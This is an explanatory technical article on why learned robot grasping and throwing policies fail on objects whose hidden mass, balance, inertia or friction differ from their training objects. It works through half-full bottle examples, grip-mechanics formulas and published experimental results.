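# Why learned robot grasping and throwing policies fail when an object's physical properties change

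## Learned grasping and throwing policies and the properties they depend on

A robot policy is the learned rule that turns a robot's observations into its next movement. Researchers have trained policies that pick objects out of cluttered bins and throw them into boxes beyond the arm's reach. Such a policy tends to work on its training objects and others that resemble them. It can fail on an object that looks like a training object but is heavier, balances differently or is more slippery, because a camera image doesn't directly show these properties.

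A policy trained on full, opaque water bottles might lift them nearly every time. If the robot is then given a half-full bottle with the same label, cap and outline, the image looks the same, so the arm makes the movement that suited the full bottle. But the half-full bottle weighs about half as much, its center of mass is lower, and the water inside shifts whenever the arm speeds up or slows down. The same movement may still work for a gentle lift, but a throw leaves much less room for error.

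Researchers have deliberately set up scenes in which objects look the same but have different physical properties. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes a robot that has to cross a tabletop of opaque bottles without tipping any of them. The bottles look alike but differ in friction, mass or balance. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) filled a simulated milk carton, increasing its mass from 31.7 to 308.9 grams without changing any pixels.

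### What a policy receives and what it puts out

*TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the simpler arrangements, a single arm that grasps objects from a bin and throws them into boxes. The policy receives a colour-and-depth image of the bin, converted to a view from above, and the position of the target box. It outputs a position and angle for the gripper, chosen from every pixel of the image at 16 orientations, and a release speed for that grasp. The designers fixed the rest of the release by hand, so the arm always lets go at the same height and distance from its base, aiming 45 degrees upward.

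The grasp is an open-loop motion, meaning that the robot carries it out as planned without using sensors to correct it. The gripper comes down, closes and rises 10 centimetres. The robot then checks the gap between its fingertips, which shows whether it is holding an object but not how heavy the object is. Zeng and colleagues list the system's reliance on the image alone to infer an object's properties as one of its limits.

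Closed-loop control keeps correcting the movement from sensor readings. Many current policies fall between open-loop and closed-loop control. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs robot movements. VLAs commonly output a short run of future commands, called a chunk, and several of the models that Xu tested plan and execute 50 steps at a time. New observations can change the policy's output only when it computes the next chunk. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers both VLAs and world action models, which predict how the scene will evolve and derive the movement from that prediction. Both types plan according to the physics of their training data, and the robot executes the plan even if the physics has changed.

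A robot can get information the camera misses from proprioception, which senses its own joint positions, speeds and motor effort, and from tactile sensing, which senses contact and force at its fingers or skin. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a review by Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027), describes hardware that ranges from a single force-and-torque sensor at the wrist or fingertip, through pads with 4 to 100 sensing units, to soft fingertips with a camera inside. None of this hardware measures weight or friction before the robot touches the object.

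### How training produces the policy

In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Often a person steers the robot through the task while the system records images and movements. Xu suggests that these recordings mostly capture whether the task succeeded, so one motion that works on many objects can fill the data, and nothing in the data rewards lifting a heavier carton differently.

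Demonstrations can also come from a program. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) built a throwing benchmark from 35,357 simulated episodes. The planner that computed the throws had access to each object's mass, centre of mass and inertia, but the policies trained on those throws received only images, an instruction, the robot's own state and, in one case, readings from a wrist force sensor.

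In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to increase that reward. A simulator makes millions of attempts practical, but its physics is only approximate. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. Xiang and colleagues note that, for policies that use touch, the gap can be small when a task depends mainly on shape, but tasks that depend on force, friction and slip need much more accurate models. A common way to reduce the gap is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass, friction or lighting between attempts in simulation. Vo and colleagues did this when generating their demonstrations. They multiplied each object's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2, shifted its centre of mass by up to 15 millimetres along each axis, and scaled friction by 0.8 to 1.2, all independently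 of how the object looked.

Trial and error on a real robot avoids the simulator's errors but takes more time. Zeng and colleagues ran 15,000 training steps with more than 80 toys, blocks and household items. A camera above the boxes recorded where each throw landed, and a tilted floor let the objects slide back into the bin so that people rarely had to step in. They used residual learning, in which a policy learns only a correction to the output of a simple physical model, here the release speed given by the textbook formula for a projectile. This practice exposes the policy to real weights and real friction, but the policy can use that experience only to the extent that it can tell objects apart in the camera image.

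### Mass, balance, inertia and friction

A hidden property is a physical property that the policy's observations do not show directly. Four of them matter most in grasping and throwing.

An object's mass determines its weight and the force needed to accelerate it. The weight can be treated as acting at the centre of mass, which for objects of this size coincides with the centre of gravity. Along any direction, the position of the centre of mass is the mass-weighted average of the parts' positions, x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …).

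The moment of inertia measures an object's resistance to changes in its rotation. It is the sum of each part's mass times the square of its distance from the axis, I = m₁d₁² + m₂d₂² + …, so mass far from the axis contributes much more than the same mass close to it. The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a contact can withstand without slipping, divided by the force pressing the two surfaces together.

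Emptying half the bottle changes three of the four properties at once. Suppose a full bottle holds a slim column of water 20 centimetres tall with a mass of 500 grams, ignoring the plastic and treating the water for now as frozen in place. Pouring out half leaves 250 grams and lowers the centre of mass from 10 centimetres above the base to 5. The moment of inertia about a horizontal axis through the centre of mass falls to an eighth, because it is proportional to the mass times the square of the length, and the mass and length have both halved. If the fingers hold the bottle at mid-height, though, the relevant axis runs through the fingers, and the inertia about it falls only by half. The centre of mass, which was level with the fingers when the bottle was full, is now 5 centimetres below them.

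Different stages of a throw depend on different properties.

| Stage | What matters |
|---|---|
| Reach | None of the four, unless the hand bumps the object |
| Grip | Mass and friction together determine how hard the fingers must press |
| Lift | Mass loads the fingers and the arm; an off-centre weight also twists the object in the grip |
| Swing | Mass and moment of inertia determine the forces and torques needed; friction limits what the grip can pass on |
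| Release | Friction affects how cleanly the object leaves; centre of mass and moment of inertia affect its speed and spin |
| Flight | Moment of inertia governs the spin; mass matters mainly through air resistance |

The twisting can cause rotational slip, in which the held object turns between the fingers rather than sliding out of them. The top row matters for interpreting experiments. When Vo and colleagues sorted failed attempts by stage, about half ended with the arm making no real progress toward the object or arriving in a pose that allowed no grasp, and a hidden weight cannot explain those failures.

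### The hidden-property problem

Write o for everything the policy receives when it has to choose, p for the hidden property, and a for an action. The best action depends on both o and p:

a∗(o, p) = the action a that maximises P(success | o, a, p).

The policy computes only π(o). If a full and a half-full bottle produce the same o, they get the same π(o), even where a∗ differs between them. (Some policies draw their actions at random. Two such bottles then get the same probabilities rather than the same action.)

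A policy that cannot observe p can at best choose the action that succeeds most often across the values of p that go with its observation, which means maximising the sum over p of P(p | o) × P(success | o, a, p). The weights P(p | o) come from training, so a policy trained only on full bottles in effect gives half-full ones a weight of zero. If 80% of the training bottles are full and the rest half-full, and each kind needs a different release speed, the best choice is the speed for full bottles, and success on that mix cannot exceed 80%. Adding half-full bottles to the training set can change which speed the policy chooses, but it will still fail on some bottles in any mix of the two.

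Imitating a teacher that knows the object's physical properties p has the same problem. The teacher's action a∗(o, p) depends on p, so the demonstrations pair identical images with different throws. A policy that minimises squared error will output the average of those throws, which may suit neither object.

If one firm grip holds both bottles, the policy loses nothing by treating them alike, and much ordinary lifting probably has a similar margin for error. The hidden property causes failures when actions that work for one value of p don't work for another.

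Later observations can also reveal p. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a small push, which shows how an object responds to force. *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that models working from images could not reliably infer hidden properties, and has the robot estimate mass by handling the object, using proprioception and an ordinary gripper. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the arm's motion shifted downward once the robot had grasped an object 100 times heavier than normal. A policy that receives such readings and keeps some record of them computes π(o₁, …, oₜ) instead of π(o), so it can act differently on two bottles that looked identical at first.

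A robot can measure an object's weight by lifting it, but only after its fingers have closed. It can use that measurement to adjust the swing, but not to choose where to grip unless it puts the object down and starts again. No measurement can correct the throw after release, and an open-loop throw doesn't use anything measured during the lift.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) generalized the problem in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making, each action moves the world from one state to the next with some probability and earns a reward. In their version, those probabilities, written T(s′ | s, a, θ), also depend on a hidden parameter θ, which corresponds to p here. Their examples include a cup that may hold different amounts of liquid and a bat of unknown weight. The learner keeps a probability distribution over θ and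 narrows it with each observed movement.

This is manageable if θ stays constant throughout a task and the learner knows when a new task begins. The first assumption fails with water, because θ can change during the task. A robot can satisfy the second by treating every pick as a new task, but it then starts each pick with only a prior guess of θ.

### Three ways a property can change

In the simplest case, a property such as a bottle's weight or surface friction takes a new value and keeps it throughout the task, so one good measurement is enough. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that such changes have everyday causes, since loading changes an object's mass and wear changes its friction. Its simulated benchmark draws new values at the start of each attempt and holds them until the end. The success rates of all five models tested fell by more than half, but the benchmark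 also tilted the table and moved the camera, so the changes in physical properties may not explain the whole drop.

An offset moves the centre of mass but can leave the total weight unchanged, as when someone moves a weight inside a box from the middle to one end. The offset that matters for the grip is the distance between the fingers and the centre of mass, so a policy can create one in an unaltered object by choosing a poor place to hold it. Zeng and colleagues showed that a screwdriver gripped by the shaft flies differently from one gripped by the handle.

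A property whose value changes during the action is harder still to handle, and liquid is the usual cause. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing What You Carry*, studied this in simulation with a pickup truck that carried a partly filled water tank and was close to rolling over. They copied the vehicle's state exactly and varied only the sloshing left by an earlier manoeuvre. With a wide tank, that alone changed the best plan in most of the paired tests. The frequency of the effect will not carry over from a truck with a tonne of water to a bottle in a gripper, but the dependence on earlier motion should. In the notation above, p becomes pₜ, and the robot's own movements help to determine its next value. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a paper on teamwork, formalises this kind of change with a second transition rule that governs how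 the hidden parameter evolves within a task.

An object's physical properties can keep changing after release. In *Water Bottle Flipping Physics*, Dekker, Eek and colleagues (2017) measured the rotation of thrown, partly filled bottles and found that it slowed sharply in the air. The water spreads along the bottle and raises its moment of inertia I. Since the angular momentum L = Iω stays roughly constant, the rate of rotation ω falls. *Fluid Motion Makes the Bottle-Flip Challenge Mechanically Unintuitive But Viable* (2025) adds that the spreading water shifts the centre of mass within the bottle. Even a perfect measurement of the bottle's weight during the lift would not directly measure either change.

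Experiments often change several of these properties at once. For a test on a real arm, Vo and colleagues printed three cubes that look identical: a standard one, one with a metal insert near a corner, and a hollow one tested with low-friction tape on the fingers. The hollow-cube test changes mass and friction together. A metal insert adds mass as well as shifting the centre of mass, unless the builder removes plastic elsewhere. Swapping a full bottle for a half-full one changes even more, because the load is lighter, the centre of mass is lower and the water can move. To find out which change spoils a throw, an experimenter would need bottles of equal total mass: one with a solid weight in the middle, one with the same weight at the end, and one with the same mass of water free to move.

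## How an off-centre load turns or drops a held object

A two-finger gripper presses on an object from opposite sides, and friction at the two pads has to carry the weight. If the grip is too weak, the object slides out of the fingers or turns about the line between them. A light bottle with an off-centre load can turn in a grip that holds a heavier, balanced bottle steady.

### Conditions for a steady grip

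Suppose each finger presses horizontally with a force N, the friction coefficient is μ, and the arm is still. Each pad can carry at most μN along its face, so the two pads support an object of mass m only if

m·g < 2μN,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the arm accelerates upward, that acceleration adds to g.

Let d be the horizontal distance between the line joining the fingers and the centre of mass. The weight exerts a moment, or turning effect, of m·g·d about that line. If each of two fingertips touched the object at a single point, they could not resist this moment, because the object could turn about the line through the two points without sliding at either. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *TacDexGrasp* that a rigid object held at three or more contacts, not all on one line, cannot turn in the hand without sliding at one or more of them. The proof doesn't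 cover two-finger grippers, which have to rely on the width of their pads to resist the moment.

Take a round pad of radius a that presses evenly, with a pressure of N/(πa²). A thin ring of the pad at distance r from its centre has an area of 2πr·dr, and the friction on that ring acts with a lever arm of r. Adding up the rings from the centre to the edge gives the largest moment one pad can resist:

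∫₀ᵃ μ · N/(πa²) · r · 2πr dr = (2/3)μNa.

Two pads resist twice as much, so the object stays put only if

m·g·d < (4/3)μNa.

Comparing the two limits shows that, as the grip loosens, an object turns before it slides if d is more than two-thirds of the pad's radius. For pads with a radius of 1 cm, that is an offset of about 7 mm, which is easy to exceed when gripping a long object.

In *Center-of-Mass-based Robust Grasp Planning for Unknown Objects Using Tactile-Visual Sensors*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that held objects turned far more often than they slid out of the fingers. They lifted tools, boxes and a weighted LEGO model with a two-finger gripper and collected 1,039 slip samples. Only 14 were slides, so they left slides out of their analysis. However, they had chosen many of the objects for their uneven weight, and their gripper pressed with at least 20 newtons. Slides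 would probably make up a larger share of slips with compact objects and weaker grippers.

The factor of 2/3 assumes even pressure. A soft, rounded fingertip presses hardest in the middle, where friction has the shortest lever arm, and for a commonly used rounded pressure profile the factor drops to 3π/16, or about 0.59. *Robust Planning for Multi-stage Forceful Manipulation* (2022) uses 0.6. Soft pads partly compensate by spreading as they press. For the silicone fingertips in *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (Huang, Sui and colleagues, 2025), the contact radius grows with the pressing force to the power 0.259, so doubling the squeeze raises the moment a fingertip can resist by a factor of about 2.4.

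### Why carrying weight weakens the resistance to turning

*Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping* (2016), a primer, gives separate inequalities for the limits on sliding and twisting, but the same friction must resist both. Each small patch of the pad can push back with a force of at most μ times the pressure on it, and only in one direction at a time. To resist a pure twist, the patches push in a circle around the pad's centre, so their forces cancel and provide no upward support. If the load is pure weight with no twist, they all push upward and their turning effects cancel. An off-centre load requires both upward support and resistance to twisting, so every patch pushes in an intermediate direction and the pad reaches neither of its separate maximums.

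The boundary of the force and moment combinations that a pad can supply is called its limit surface. *Regrasping by Fixtureless Fixturing* (2018) credits the idea to Goyal, and credits two later pairs of researchers, Howe and Cutkosky and Xydas and Kao, with showing that an ellipsoid approximates it well. If the two pads share the load equally, the condition for a steady grip becomes

(m·g / 2μN)² + (m·g·d / (4/3)μNa)² < 1.

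Each term is the load as a fraction of the most the pads could bear if that load acted alone. When an object loads the pads to 60% of their sliding limit, they keep only 80% of their maximum resistance to turning, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

Rearranging the condition gives the squeeze that an object needs:

N > (m·g / 2μ) × √(1 + (3d/2a)²).

The part before the root is the squeeze force a balanced object needs, and the root is the factor by which an offset multiplies it. This factor is 1.8 when the centre of mass lies one pad radius from the grip, 3.2 at two radii and 7.6 at five. With pads of 1 cm radius, a policy that has learned to press 50% harder than its balanced training objects need will lose its grip once the centre of mass is more than about 7.5 mm from the fingers, even if the object's weight is unchanged.

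Huang and colleagues tested a fuller version of this calculation on a real gripper. They lifted an object, loosened the fingers until it began to slide slowly, and recorded the force, repeating this five times at each grip position. The required force rose rapidly as the grip moved away from the centre of mass. The calculated values were within 0.18 newtons of the measured ones for both a flat-sided and a curved object.

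In two experiments where robots turned objects on purpose, gripping further off-centre helped the object turn. *Pneumatic Shape-shifting Fingers to Reorient and Grasp* (2018) describes a robot that picks up objects away from their middle so that they swing to vertical between its fingers. The further off-centre the grip, the harder the robot could squeeze without stopping the swing. In *Rotating Objects via In-Hand Pivoting using Vision, Force and Touch* (2023), a robot turned a box more reliably when it gripped the box further from the centre of mass.

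A planner can also allow for disturbances by keeping a margin inside the limit surface. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) shrinks the surface by a chosen fraction, so that an unexpected push or twist within that margin doesn't cause a slip.

### A full bottle and a half-full one

Suppose, for example, that a robot holds a straight-sided bottle at mid-height between two fingers. The bottle is 20 cm tall and holds 600 ml, so its radius is about 3.1 cm. Its plastic shell has a mass of 30 grams, spread evenly along its height. Each finger presses with a force of 15 newtons through a pad of radius 1 cm, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The two pads can carry 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 newtons of weight, or resist a moment of (4/3) × 0.5 × 15 × 0.01 = 0.100 newton-metres.

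The full bottle has a mass of 0.63 kg and weighs 6.2 newtons. Its centre of mass lies midway between the fingers at any tilt, so its weight exerts no moment, and a squeeze of just over 6 newtons per finger would hold it. The grip applies more than twice that force.

The half-full bottle has a mass of 0.33 kg and weighs only 3.2 newtons. Suppose the robot tilts it until its axis is 30° from level, with the base at the lower end. The water runs toward the base and its surface stays horizontal, so it reaches 15.4 cm from the base along the lower wall but only 4.6 cm along the upper wall. The water's centre of mass is then 4.64 cm from the grip along the bottle's axis and 0.41 cm from the axis on the lower side. The horizontal distance from the grip is

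4.64 × cos 30° − 0.41 × sin 30° = 3.81 cm.

The shell is balanced at the grip, so it adds no moment. The total moment is therefore 0.300 × 9.81 × 0.0381 = 0.112 newton-metres. Carrying the weight reduces the pads' resistance to turning from 0.100 to 0.100 × √(1 − (3.2/15)²) = 0.098 newton-metres. The moment exceeds this resistance, so the bottle turns.

Each finger would have to press with about 17 newtons to hold this bottle, nearly three times the force the full bottle needs. A robot that weighed the bottle and loosened its grip because it was lighter would make the failure more likely.

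The result is close, so small changes in the assumptions matter. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the grip would hold the bottle at this tilt. But rounded fingertips would lower the resistance to about 0.09 newton-metres, and the bottle would turn sooner.

### Why a level half-full bottle is unstable

When the half-full bottle lies exactly level, the water spreads along its whole length. The centre of mass is directly below the grip, so there is no moment. But this balance is unstable, because any tilt sends water toward the lower end.

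Let L be the bottle's length, R its radius and φ a small tilt in radians. Since the surface stays horizontal, the water becomes deeper by xφ at a distance x from the middle on the lower side, and shallower by the same amount on the upper side. The transfer moves the water's centre of mass toward the lower end by

φ × L² / (3πR),

which is about 2.4 mm per degree for this bottle. One effect works against the shift. The water's centre of mass sits 4R/(3π), or 1.3 cm, below the axis, so the tilt also swings it back toward the upper end, as with a pendulum. That returns only 0.2 mm per degree. The remaining 2.2 mm adds a moment that pushes the lower end further down, which moves more water. Comparing the two expressions shows that the water's shift wins whenever L is greater than 2R, so every half-full cylinder that is longer than it is wide is unstable when it lies level.

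Friction at the pads can still hold the bottle through a small tilt. The table compares the moment at larger tilts with a resistance of 0.098 newton-metres.

| Tilt from level | Horizontal distance from grip to water's centre of mass | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 cm | 0 N·m |
| 5° | 1.1 cm | 0.032 N·m |
| 10° | 2.1 cm | 0.062 N·m |
| 17° | 3.3 cm | 0.098 N·m |
| 30° | 3.8 cm | 0.112 N·m |
| 45° | 3.3 cm | 0.097 N·m |
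| 60° | 2.4 cm | 0.070 N·m |
| 90° (upright) | 0 cm | 0 N·m |

The bottle stays put up to about 17° and then begins to turn. Friction exceeds the moment again beyond about 45°, but the bottle is already moving, and where it stops depends on its speed and the pads' sliding friction.

Soft pads make matters worse because they twist a little before they slip. If the two pads together twist by more than a degree for every 0.0064 newton-metres, the tilt of a level bottle grows without any slipping. Huang and colleagues saw this in their silicone fingertips, where objects rotated slightly under gravity but did not slip.

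### Centre of mass against fill level

An upright bottle is much easier to hold. When the fingers grip it at mid-height, the centre of mass of a partly filled bottle is directly below them, so d is zero at every fill level. A policy trained on full bottles may therefore lift half-full ones without trouble and fail only when the task tilts them.

Nassoy, Nguyen Huu and colleagues (2024), in *A simple numerical model of the water bottle flipping experiment*, give the position of the centre of mass with the shell included. Measured upward from the base, it is

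y = (H₀L + h²) / (2(H₀ + h)),

where h is the depth of the water and H₀ is the depth of water that would weigh as much as the shell. For the 600 ml bottle H₀ is 1 cm. The last column of the table shows the moment at a mid-height grip if the contents froze in the base and the bottle were then laid level.

| Water | Height of centre of mass | Moment if frozen and level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ml | 10.0 cm | 0 N·m |
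| 60 ml | 4.0 cm | 0.053 N·m |
| 107 ml | 3.6 cm | 0.087 N·m |
| 150 ml | 3.8 cm | 0.110 N·m |
| 300 ml | 5.5 cm | 0.147 N·m |
| 450 ml | 7.7 cm | 0.110 N·m |
| 600 ml | 10.0 cm | 0 N·m |

An empty bottle and a full one balance at the same point. As the bottle fills, its centre of mass drops quickly and then climbs slowly. Water added at the surface lowers the centre of mass while the surface is below that point and raises it afterwards. The centre of mass is therefore lowest when the surface reaches it, at a depth of √(H₀² + H₀L) − H₀, which is 3.6 cm here, or 18% full. Without the shell, the centre of mass would always be at half the water's depth.

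When a bottle's contents are frozen, the moment on the grip is proportional to h(L − h), where h is the fill height and L is the bottle's length, so it peaks when the bottle is exactly half full. The bottle with the lowest centre of mass exerts a smaller moment because it holds little water.

### Why shape alone leads to the middle

If an object has the same density throughout, its centre of mass is at its geometric centre. A planner that uses only the outline and assumes even density will therefore aim for the geometric centre, where d would be zero. This works for most boxes, cartons and full bottles.

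Training does little to correct the assumption. Feng and colleagues observed in 2020 that existing grasping methods learned from object shapes and ignored mass and material, whether their data came from real robots or simulation. Their robot chose its first grasp by searching the object's outline for two points where the fingers could press against each other. The search tried a range of friction coefficients but had no term for weight or balance. According to *Learning to Double Guess* (2025), much recent research still focuses on grasping the object and overlooks how the grasping point affects what happens next.

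Some systems aim for a handle instead because they learn from where people hold things, but this can be worse. Xiangli, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation*, give the example of a hammer, whose heavy head may stay on the table when a robot grips the handle.

### Measured failures on unevenly weighted objects

Xiangli and colleagues tested ten tools, including wrenches, a chisel and a hammer, on a small arm with a two-finger gripper. They found the balance points of similar tools by hanging them from a string. With no new training for the target tool, the system matched an image of the tool to stored images of the similar ones, transferred the balance point and chose the proposed grasp nearest to it. It succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 58% for the same system without the balance-point step and 27% for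 KGNv2, an existing method that infers grasps from points it detects on the object.

The 18-point gap between 76% and 58% is a better measure of how much an unknown centre of mass reduces success than the comparison with KGNv2, which differs from the new system in many other ways. The results for individual tools support that reading. With the balance-point step, success on an ordinary wrench rose from 20% to 50%. It stayed at 40% on the hammer, where the matching often failed because the handle and head were both silver and round.

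Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a larger effect in *XDen-1K*. They used X-ray scans to reconstruct the density inside 1,000 everyday objects, then tested grasps with a Franka arm and a two-finger gripper. AnyGrasp, a widely used planner that works from camera data, proposed the candidate grasps. The robot succeeded 27.5% of the time with AnyGrasp's own choice, 55% with the candidate nearest to a centre of mass estimated from images, and 77.75% with the candidate nearest to the centre of mass from the X-ray reconstruction. The torque on the robot's wrist fell from 0.521 to 0.435 newton-metres.

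Some of that 50-point gain may come from grasping nearer the middle of the object rather than from knowing its centre of mass. AnyGrasp's preferred grasp can be well away from the middle, and the experiment had no condition in which the robot took the candidate nearest the geometric centre. The increase from 55% to 77.75% is easier to interpret, because the robot followed the same rule in both conditions and only the accuracy of the centre of mass changed.

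Adding fingers doesn't remove the problem if the hand has no touch sensing. Ke and colleagues compared several ways of controlling a multi-fingered hand, with 20 trials for each group of objects. BODex, which closes the fingers to a computed position without using touch, held rigid objects of regular shape in every trial but held long objects, such as bottles and a juice pack, in only 45%. A controller that used touch to adjust each finger's force held the long objects in 80% of trials. The two groups differed in mass and friction as well as length, so balance alone doesn't explain the drop from 100% to 45%.

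These figures also depend on how each test defines success. A test that records only whether the object left the table counts a bottle that swings round between the fingers as a success. *DISF* (2025) applies a stricter rule in simulation, requiring the object to end up close to its intended position and orientation. Under that rule, the best of three planners succeeded with 7 of 10 household objects, and the other two failed with all 10.

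Huang and colleagues separated balance from other factors most cleanly, by keeping the object the same and changing only where the fingers closed. Their robot first lifted each object slowly and measured its weight, friction and centre of mass. It then regrasped the object ten times at random positions, using the calculated force, up to 15 newtons. For objects with poor results, they repeated the test with positions closer to the centre of mass.

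| Object | Distance of grip from centre of mass | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | −15 to 160 mm | 20% |
| Hammer | −15 to 15 mm | 100% |
| Champagne glass | 80 to 160 mm | 30% |
| Champagne glass | 80 to 90 mm | 100% |
| Tofu | −20 to 20 mm | 10% |
| Tofu | −3 to 3 mm | 100% |
| Half-full juice bottle | −20 to 80 mm | 40% |
| Half-full juice bottle | −20 to 50 mm | 80% |

Mass and friction were the same in each pair of rows, so the position of the grip accounts for the difference. The hammer and the glass slipped because grips far from the centre of mass needed more than the gripper's maximum of 15 newtons. The tofu broke at just over 3 newtons, so a squeeze strong enough to stop it turning would have crushed it. These failures happened even though the robot had data on each object's weight and balance. A policy without either would have no basis for pressing harder when the grip was far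 from the centre of mass, and would probably fail at grips closer to it.

The half-full juice bottle never reached 100% success, although it had the highest friction coefficient (2.03) of the ten objects tested. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the juice, which moved when the robot gripped the bottle in a new place, so the centre of mass measured during the first lift was no longer correct.

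## How a moved centre of mass changes a throw

Once an object is in the air, its centre of mass follows a parabola and the rest of the object turns about that point. Where it lands depends on how the centre of mass was moving when the fingers let go. The robot controls how its fingers move, but if the centre of mass isn't between them, its velocity differs from theirs. A policy that can't detect this difference will throw too far or not far enough.

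### From grip speed to landing point

Assume for now that the object stays rigidly fixed in the grip until it leaves the hand at a single instant. The velocity of its centre of mass is then

v = v_grip + ω × r,

where v_grip is the velocity of the point between the fingers, ω is the rate at which the hand turns, in radians per second, and r is the vector from the fingers to the centre of mass. If the hand swings in a vertical plane and the centre of mass is a distance d from the fingers, the second term is a velocity of ωd at right angles to r.

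Suppose the object leaves at speed v and angle θ above the horizontal, and lands at the height it started from. Ignoring air resistance, it stays in the air for 2v sin θ / g while moving forward at v cos θ, so its range is

R = v² sin 2θ / g.

For small changes in speed and angle, this gives

ΔR / R ≈ 2 Δv / v + 2 cot(2θ) Δθ.

A 1% error in release speed causes a 2% error in range. Zeng and colleagues fixed TossingBot's release angle at 45°, where small errors in angle hardly change the range.

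When the 20 cm bottle is half full, with its 300 ml of water frozen in the base, its centre of mass is 4.5 cm from a grip at mid-height. If the robot swings it with the base pointing outward, the centre of mass is 4.5 cm further from the arm's centre of rotation than the fingers are. The fingers move at 3 m/s, 45° upward, while the arm turns at 4 rad/s, so the offset adds 4 × 0.045 = 0.18 m/s in the direction of the throw. A full bottle, which balances at the fingers, leaves at 3 m/s and travels 0.92 m. The half-full bottle leaves at 3.18 m/s, which is 6% faster, and travels 1.03 m, about 12% further.

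The centre of mass also starts from a different place, but at 45° this makes almost no difference to the distance of the throw. In an underarm swing it starts 3.2 cm further forward and 3.2 cm lower, and the effects of these two changes on the distance cancel to within about a millimetre.

These speeds are realistic for a common research arm. *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a top hand speed of about 3.75 m/s for the Kuka iiwa 7 and a longest throw of about 1.5 m. The planner treats each object as a point at a known position in the hand. If that position is wrong by 4.5 cm, nothing later in the plan corrects the error.

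Turning the bottle round reverses the error. With the base pointing back toward the arm, the centre of mass moves at only 2.82 m/s and the bottle lands 0.81 m away. A policy that uses the same movement to throw two identical opaque bottles, one held each way, could miss by 11 cm in either direction.

Turning the wrist quickly makes the error much larger. In *Robotic Boomerang Throwing via Model-Based Release Design* (Liu, Jones and Billard, 2026), the arm's wrist can turn at 14 rad/s, and its hand reached 20 rad/s during a throw. In the table, the fingers always move at 3 m/s and only the turning rate changes.

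| Turning rate of the hand | Release speed, base outward | Range, base outward | Range, base inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rad/s | 3.00 m/s | 0.92 m | 0.92 m |
| 4 rad/s | 3.18 m/s | 1.03 m | 0.81 m |
| 8 rad/s | 3.36 m/s | 1.15 m | 0.71 m |
| 14 rad/s | 3.63 m/s | 1.34 m | 0.57 m |
| 20 rad/s | 3.90 m/s | 1.55 m | 0.45 m |

The effect of a moved centre of mass depends on the distance ρ = v_grip / ω between the fingers and the point about which the hand is turning at that moment. Moving the centre of mass a distance d directly away from that point multiplies the range by (1 + d/ρ)². At 4 rad/s ρ is 75 cm, about the length of an arm, but at 14 rad/s it is only 21 cm. *FlipItRight* (Dawne and Park, 2026) mentions an earlier test that allowed a landing error of 5 cm. To stay within that error on this throw, the offset can be at most 2 cm at 4 rad/s and 6 mm at 14 rad/s.

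Shifting the centre of mass along the hand's path, rather than across it, changes the throw's direction but barely changes its speed. At 4 rad/s, a 4.5 cm offset changes the direction by 3.4°. This shortens a 45° throw by 3 mm, but can lengthen or shorten a 30° throw by about 7%.

Many throws end in a box below the hand. If the object leaves at a height h above the target with an upward speed v_z, it stays in the air for

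t = (v_z + √(v_z² + 2gh)) / g.

With a drop of half a metre, the full bottle travels 1.28 m and the half-full one 1.40 m. The relative error falls from 12% to 10%, but the miss is still about 12 cm.

Landing orientation also changes, even if both bottles spin at the same rate, because the one thrown faster stays in the air longer. With the hand turning at 14 rad/s, the full bottle would rotate 347° before landing and the half-full one 420°. Slowing the rotation isn't easy on an arm with rotating joints. *Learning to Throw-Flip* (2025) points out that such an arm gains speed by turning faster, so a longer throw usually comes with more spin.

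### What happens while the fingers open

The grip, which this calculation treats as rigid, may fail before the robot releases the bottle. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to reach 3 m/s, the fingers accelerate at 10 m/s², about as much as gravity. A half-full bottle of 0.33 kg, with its centre of mass 4.5 cm from the fingers, then exerts a moment of about 0.15 newton-metres on the finger pads, not counting the moment from its weight. The 15-newton grip that easily held the full bottle can resist only about 0.1 newton-metres, so the bottle would start to turn during the swing.

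Squeezing harder prevents this, but it can also slow the release. Dawne and Park had to grip a 100-gram block harder than a 150-gram one, because the lighter block, which was longer, slipped during the swing at the lower force. The heavier block came free 1 to 1.5 milliseconds after the fingers began to move. The lighter one took 20 to 23 milliseconds, and its average landing point was 0.8 to 5.2 cm short of the target. It landed properly in 27 of 30 throws, compared with 30 of 30 for the heavier block. The slow release may not explain all of that, since the lighter block was also thinner and had a smaller face to land on.

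Other grippers take longer to release an object. *Learning to Throw-Flip* gives about 50 milliseconds for the grip to fade, and Liu and colleagues give about 100 milliseconds for their boomerang throws. A hand moving at 3 m/s travels 15 cm in 50 milliseconds, so the object leaves somewhere along that stretch of the swing rather than at one point.

As the fingers separate, the pressing force drops, and so does the friction available at the pads. An object with its weight far to one side usually starts to pivot first and may then slide as well. Friction keeps pushing on it in directions that depend on how it moves against the pads. When the pressing force reaches zero, the object flies off with the speed and spin it has at that moment.

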